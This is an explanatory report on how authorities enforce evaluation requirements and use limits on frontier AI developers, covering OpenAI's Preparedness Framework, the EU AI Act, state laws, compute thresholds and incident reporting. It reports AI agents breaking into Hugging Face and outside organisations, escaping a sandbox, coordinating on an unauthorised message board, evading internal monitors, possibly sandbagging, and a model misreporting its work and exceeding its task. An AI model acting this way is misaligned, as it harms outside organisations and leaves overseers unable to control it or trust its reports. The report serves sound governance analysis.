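# Enforcing use limits and evaluation requirements on AI developers

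## What the authority wants and what the developer controls

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each largely decides for itself what to train, how to test it, when to release it and to whom. Governments have started to set rules on those decisions, partly because the newest models can find and exploit flaws in computer systems and have sometimes taken harmful actions that no user asked for. A central authority is a body that sets or enforces such a rule, such as the European Commission or a state attorney general. A developer is an organisation that trains a model and decides on its testing, release and terms of use.

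The authority may want someone competent to look for dangerous skills before a model goes on sale, or it may want to keep a model that can break into hospital computers away from people who would use it that way. It can't achieve either result itself. The developer's staff choose the training data, run the tests, write the terms of use and read the logs, and most of the evidence about how well they did so stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the difficulty as circular because regulators need information for oversight that they could only compel developers to provide through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

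### A model's life, stage by stage

The developer decides how much computation and what data to use in training, and which behaviour to reward. Outsiders mostly learn of these decisions afterwards, from the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August under new security requirements it had set itself, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and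 a half hours later. The public learned of the incident on 25 September.

Internal testing follows a document of the developer's own making. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

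- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only the goal.

OpenAI tested its model Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI then classified the model as Critical. The company had written the threshold, designed the replacement test and decided the classification itself. Choosing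 the harsher classification counts in its favour, but outsiders see the result and little of how OpenAI reached it. They usually learn about such tests from the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also evaluates models, but these results too are published in the developer's own document.

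Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without release. Outsiders see least of this use, since there are no customers to complain and no reviewers to test the model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, built to comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as write access to experimental code or the power to launch training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. OpenAI now puts models through an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its makers and users intend) that can block them from internal use, which the public knows from a single line in its *Safety overview* (2026). Earlier in the year, during limited internal use of one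 long-running model, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, paused access and later restored it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed this on 20 July, several weeks after access was restored.

The easiest way to judge how much stays hidden is to list what developers could disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what share of internal computation goes to in-house models, whether those models work without human direction for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They accept that some of this information would help competitors, and suggest publishing summaries while giving the details only to regulators and trusted third parties.

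Once a model is released, users, researchers, journalists and rivals can all try it. The developer still chooses the release date and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI, for example, concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The developer also chooses which version outsiders can try. The cybersecurity scores that OpenAI published for Astra came from a configuration with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product, so a member of the public who tried to reproduce them would be testing a different configuration.

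Access terms let the developer treat customers differently. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, and gave a more cautious model to accounts it rated as higher risk. The existence of these tiers is public, but only OpenAI knows who is in each one and why.

Updates after release can change the model or the published record about it. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) revised the card's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because the earlier evaluation had a setup error. The correction is visible in a change log.

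The developer also decides whether to withdraw a model, as long as the model runs on the developer's own machines. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Fortune reported this but did not name the model, because OpenAI had not published a name.

### Three kinds of rule and how each fails

An evaluation requirement is a rule that specified people must test a model for specified dangers at a specified time. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, would require tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and loss of human control. A use limit restricts what people may do with a model, such as by banning its use to write exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems. OpenAI already imposes a similar limit on its customers, and an authority could extend it to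 every developer's customers. A distribution rule sets who must, may or may not have access to a model. For example, a government could reserve a model that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests for vetted defenders, or require that its own testers get a model before the public does.

A test can go wrong through plain error, as with the HealthBench scores, or through the choice of what to test. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated tasks with a "honeypot", a planted opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard problem. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypot in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran different simulations and found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something the real target depends on. Both findings may well be right,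 since the simulations gave the models different opportunities to attack. But either set of simulations would satisfy a rule that only required developers to test for unauthorised attacks.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. He suspects that the model held back on some biology tests. That is his best guess at why OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI's results declined slightly on the tests for the High level and showed a small net gain on the harder tests for the Critical level. The disagreement between OpenAI's and Sequitur's results is more certain than his explanation for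 it. If a test is bad, someone can run a better one while the developer still holds the model.

Violations of use limits are harder to detect, because a forbidden request may look like millions of permitted ones. Attackers and defenders, for example, both ask the model to find flaws in software. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusal, though other filters back it up. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. An authority would need the developer's logs to find out how often people broke the limit.

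A breach of a distribution rule may be permanent. Some developers publish open weights, the model's parameters, for anyone to download and run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed such a release on 12 July 2025, in a post that PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduced. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him giving as a reason that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A model on the developer's servers is easier to control because the company can close an account. But the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, and may have used its answers to train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. A distribution rule therefore has to work before access begins.

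### The five links of enforcement

Enforcing any of these rules depends on five things: a clear rule, detection of a breach, proof of it, a consequence for the developer, and correction of the harm or the risk. Internal use shows how each can fail. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, found that governance of internal use was apparently absent. Legislators have since filled some of the gaps, and those that remain affect different parts of enforcement.

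Kwon and Casper point out a lack of clarity in the California and New York laws, which name internal use but leave the trigger word "extensively" undefined, so a developer can argue that its own use falls short. Detection is a problem for the federal evaluation bill, because officials could demand code, data and model weights but would first need to know which company to ask. Developers may miss things too. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Proof is a problem in California, which receives summaries of developers' risk assessments without the underlying test data and cannot show from a summary alone that the summary is false.

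The federal bill's enforcement provisions apply only on external release, so a company that never releases its model faces no consequence under them. Correction means that the developer retests the model, closes access to it or switches it off, whereas a fine alone leaves the dangerous model running. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

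The links multiply. Let each probability below be the chance that a link holds, given that all the earlier ones did:

P(breach corrected) = P(clear rule) × P(detection) × P(proof) × P(consequence) × P(correction)

If each of the five links holds 90% of the time, an invented figure, the authority corrects about 59% of breaches. If detection alone drops to 10%, the authority corrects under 7%, and perfecting the other four links would raise that only to 10%. Heavier fines do little for an authority that rarely detects breaches. The formula leaves out deterrence, which helps the authority because a developer that expects the whole chain to hold may comply before anyone checks. It also leaves out developers that restrain themselves for their own reasons.

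### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI did restrain itself on 28 September 2026, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less supervision. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Mint adds that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

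The company chose the tests, set the passing standard, judged the result and made the decision. Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them. Outsiders could learn that the model had failed, but not by how much or on what scale.

A defender of self-regulation can fairly cite this case. OpenAI found the fault before release, knew the model better than any official could have, and accepted a delay while competing hard with Anthropic. The next release is harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI wrote that the new model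 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Perhaps the November shortfall was much smaller, or perhaps OpenAI weighed it differently the second time. Distinguishing these explanations would require both models' scores on the same tests and a passing standard written down beforehand. OpenAI disclosed the weakness candidly, but no one else had a say in whether it mattered.

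### Who can compel a developer

Few authorities can compel AI developers to accept use limits or evaluations. The EU has binding powers, and its obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists four US states with binding laws: California, whose law took effect in January 2026; New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027; Illinois, which requires annual independent audits from 2028; and Connecticut, which has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, including an accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress by December on which mandatory measures could become law. Most national AI safety institutes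 also depend on developers' agreement and test only what developers are willing to show them.

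## Writing a rule that can be checked

Even a binding law is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether a developer has broken it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses legal force separately from clarity, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty. A rule that an official can check specifies whom it binds, what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, by when, and what record proves that the developer did it.

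"Developers must test their models adequately" settles only the first of these, and loosely. A developer can call almost any test adequate, so the authority would have to win an argument about good testing before it could allege a breach. A checkable version might read:

> This rule applies to any company that had revenue above $500 million last year and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company must give the model to an external evaluator at least 30 days before any customer uses it or any employee lets it launch training runs, whichever comes first. The evaluator must run the authority's current list of cyberattack, biological-weapon and sabotage tests on a version that does not refuse requests. Before that first use, the company must file the results, the test settings, the number of attempts and an identifier for the exact version tested. The company must keep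 the logs for five years.

An official can check the company's revenue against its accounts and its computation against its chip records, and can see from the filing date whether the company was late. An identifier for the tested configuration matters because developers sometimes sell a different one, as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity scores. The authority keeps the list of tests so that it can replace any that leak into training data.

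This precision has drawbacks. A company may train its model to look harmless on a known list of attacks, or stop training just short of 10^26 operations. The clause also sets no passing score, so a company whose model could carry out every attack on the list would comply by filing that result on time. For a bad result to block a release, a legislature has to specify the blocking score, which is harder to agree on than a filing date.

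### What four laws require

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and offers it in the EU. Article 53 requires every such provider to document certain information for authorities or for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training, as the European Commission explained in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

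Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the legal term for the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate risks at EU level, and report serious incidents. An official can check whether the documents exist, but experts can disagree about whether a test reflected the state of the art.

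A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the missing detail. For example, signatories agree to report evaluation results for a model that testers have "fully elicited", meaning they tried to bring out everything it can do. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still meet the Article 55 duties, but the Commission would have to argue a case against it from the Act's broader wording.

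California's SB 53 regulates two tiers of developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering topics such as intended uses and restrictions, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages internal use.

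The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. The committee says the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Developers must explain whether and how they manage these risks, so a thin explanation may satisfy the statute. They must also send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify.

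New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation and banned them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The ban would have applied to the danger itself rather than to documents about it, but an official would have had to prove in each case that the risk was unreasonable. The signed law is closer to California's. Before the governor signed it, opponents succeeded in removing a requirement to use outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

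Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definitions repeat California's almost word for word. It requires more proof from developers than California's law does. Large developers must undergo the annual audits and publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The bill defines "deploy" to exclude access given mainly for research or evaluation. Without that exception, a developer that lent a model to outside testers might trigger the duties that apply on release.

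| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Large frontier developers | Same two tiers as California |
| Safety framework | Duty to assess and mitigate risk; the code asks signatories for a framework | Publish and follow | Publish and implement | Publish and follow |
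| Outside checks | The Act itself requires none | Disclose whether outsiders took part | Disclose whether outsiders took part | Annual independent audit |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and regards them as a national standard in practice because developers operate their models in all three states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the framework duties in a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely match those in the state laws. EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation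 and violations of fundamental rights. CSIS finds broad agreement on having developers write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. An official can verify most of the resulting paperwork, but neither SB 53 nor SB 315 sets a test result that would keep a model off the market.

### Compute thresholds

California, Illinois and the EU all use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while the two states start at 10^26. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and a common estimate of the total is:

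C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust it. Some models use only part of themselves for any given token, so N counts the active parameters. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens gives:

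C = 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26

That is 18 times the EU's threshold and almost twice California's. The company knows N and D before training begins, so it can predict which rules will apply without having to test a model.

An authority can check the answer against chip records. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training run of its V3 model. Assuming each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 showed how much a model's reasoning could improve with further training after the main run.

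The simple estimate leaves out that later training. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the successful attempts. If the model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts, training on them adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. But generating the attempts takes another 3 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. The company's duties in this example therefore depend on whether the computing used to generate the attempts counts. The Illinois bill includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both generating the attempts and training on them. The Future of Privacy Forum reads California's definition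 as including later fine-tuning and modifications.

However compute is counted, a threshold can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training, a concern raised by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. In its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to overtake today's frontier models soon. It adds that whether the internal model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was above the threshold cannot be determined from public data. If the model was below it, California's reporting duty did not cover it.

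Lawmakers can change the threshold, but California has made this slow. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The EU can extend its rules to a smaller model by designating it, which is faster but gives the developer less certainty in advance about whether it will be covered.

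A threshold can also apply to the company. Debates over AI rules are usually about whether to regulate models or uses, and a second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to both. A rule triggered by a developer's size or research spending covers all the company's AI work, including small models and those it never releases. Auditors already check revenue and spending, and a company can't lower either by training more efficiently. The Institute for Law & AI applies this reasoning to incident reporting, and wants frontier developers to cover all their foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training.

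Measuring developers by size also leaves gaps. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell may have almost no revenue, so under SB 53 it could train a model far above 10^26 operations and have only the lower tier of duties. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover large companies that spend heavily on harmless models. Combining the tests with "or" instead of California's "and" would leave fewer gaps but bind some companies that pose little danger.

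### Laws that enforce the developer's own framework

SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and only the Attorney General can sue under this clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The clause turns a company policy into something close to a regulation. Legislators don't need to know which tests are best, and the company can't easily complain that a rule it wrote itself is unworkable. But the Attorney General has to deal with any ambiguities the company left in the text.

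The first public dispute arose within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework then required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

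OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had put this clarification in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. Using proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had found no such autonomy in the model, though it has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

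The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so there was no official answer on which reading was right when Nolan reported the case.

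Anyone can read the framework and form a view on what it requires, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, because the evidence consists of proxy tests that OpenAI chose and judged. The statute's good-faith exception may not help the company much, because it protects honest and reasonable statements, and the clause on breaking one's own framework has no such exception. There would have been much less to argue about if the framework had named the autonomy test and the score that triggered the safeguards.

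OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by amending the framework the day before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The new text can therefore take effect before the public sees it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting a voluntary plan, being honest about it, and "changing it as needed".

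Anthropic made a much larger change that same month to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was free to make the revision and did so publicly, but a Californian official who might have enforced the pledge in January could have enforced at most a weaker condition in March.

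Companies should arguably be allowed to revise these documents, because tests go out of date and a framework that nobody could change would soon require the wrong precautions. If the law made every promise permanent, careful companies would promise very little. The present arrangement also discourages promises, though less strongly, because the company with the most demanding framework has the most ways to break it. A legislature could allow revisions and still limit the harm from weaker versions, for instance by requiring notice before they take effect or by holding each model to the framework in force when its training began. It could also write a few minimum duties into the statute, where companies can't change them.

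### Unreleased models under the EU Act

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic had found three cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model its developer is still testing.

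The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' obligations for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this broad view some support, since it names risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. A Commission official made a narrower statement to Euronews, saying that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

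Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable to the incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

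Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI said that the internal model mainly responsible was never meant for public release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. On Herbosch's reading, Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report. The internal model alone could not have triggered the reporting duty, so whether the Act covers a serious attack depends partly on when a second model was released.

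Herbosch also describes a compromise that some authors favour. A model intended for the EU market would have to comply from the start of its development, but the authority could enforce the duty only after launch. The compromise fits both the Commission's lifecycle language and the Act's focus on products. It would still not cover a model that the developer plans to keep for itself.

Even if the Act applies, its remedies suit products better than experiments. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission's AI Office has the legal powers and needs political backing, staff and expertise to use them. But the power to restrict or recall a model does little about one that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He suggested checking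 whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the code of practice. He also suggested specifying what the authority could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

A clearer trigger would remove much of the uncertainty. Herbosch proposes extending incident reporting to purely internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial effect in the EU, but doubts that the current text can support this. An amendment could also apply the duty to every model trained by a company that already sells one in the EU. When Hardwareluxx published its report, the Commission had asked the two companies for information and had not found a breach.

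## Finding out what the developer has done

An authority usually starts investigating because it has heard that something went wrong and needs the details, as the Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic. It can read what the company publishes, wait for the company to report, listen to employees, demand answers, search offices or check what the company's chips were used for. The more intrusive methods generally give better evidence, but most of them still rely on the developer's own records, and a breach that nobody recorded may leave no evidence.

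### Published documents

Officials can obtain safety frameworks, system cards and summaries of training data for free, and compare them with earlier versions or with the released model's behavior. But as with the risk summaries that California receives, officials may be unable to tell a false statement from a true one until somebody gets the underlying data.

A missing document is much easier to spot. By August 2026, a number of companies had not published the summary of training content that the EU AI Act requires, and the Commission could see this without inside information.

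### Incident reports

An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that a model has caused, or could have caused, serious harm. It can cover events during internal testing. The developer has to notice the event, decide that the law requires a report, and describe what happened accurately. A 72-hour deadline like New York's is little help if the developer takes weeks to notice the event.

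OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). There was plenty of evidence by then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

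Anthropic's case took longer to surface. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems dated back to April. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the breaches to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, that gave the models real internet access instead of a simulation. The attacks were fairly simple and exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services.

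| | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Claude models at three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | During tests dating back to April |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Anthropic |
| When the Commission heard | In July, before OpenAI went public | By 30 July, before Anthropic went public |
| When the developer went public | Late July | 30 July |

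Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies deserve some credit for that, but most of the delay came earlier, before they understood what their models had done. OpenAI's 15-minute alert in September showed that faster detection is possible.

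Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told the Commission's scientific advisers in October that there had also been loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian and American sites among the targets. In November she told Portuguese journalists that the Commission was receiving incident reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. If she is right, stricter reporting duties would help only with the incidents that companies already know about.

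### Whistleblowers and business customers

An employee can reveal that colleagues skipped a test, or that a summary sent to the state left out the worst result. This evidence consists of what the employee knows and the documents they can lawfully show, so the developer controls it less than any other evidence from inside the company.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers. Regulators can also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests this programme as a model for AI. The same percentages of a €15 million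 fine would be €1.5–4.5 million, which an employee would have to weigh against the salary, shares and career in a small industry that they might lose.

Whistleblowing fails when the people who know about a violation are afraid to report it, or when nobody knows. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, but he expects AI systems to take over much of their work. If an AI agent starts a forbidden training run overnight, there may be a log entry but no human witness.

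Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain too. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. They are well placed to notice missing technical documentation because they need it for their own products. But they see only the released model, and some will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

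### The EU's first requests for information

A request for information is an authority's formal demand for documents or answers. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent requests for information within the month. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

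The Office sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about twenty others, according to Virkkunen's figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. An article on the legal site Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but that is probably the total for both groups.

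The safety questions covered three topics:

- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported from a speech by Virkkunen;
- the use of outside experts to test models;
- how the company monitors a model once it is on the market.

The Office also sent guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. Virkkunen has said the Act requires external testing of very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not say outsiders must do it, so a company that admitted using no outside testers might still dispute that it had broken the law.

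The copyright group consisted of companies that had neither published their training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright law.

Accounts differ on when the Office sent the requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Borak's article appeared on 26 August.

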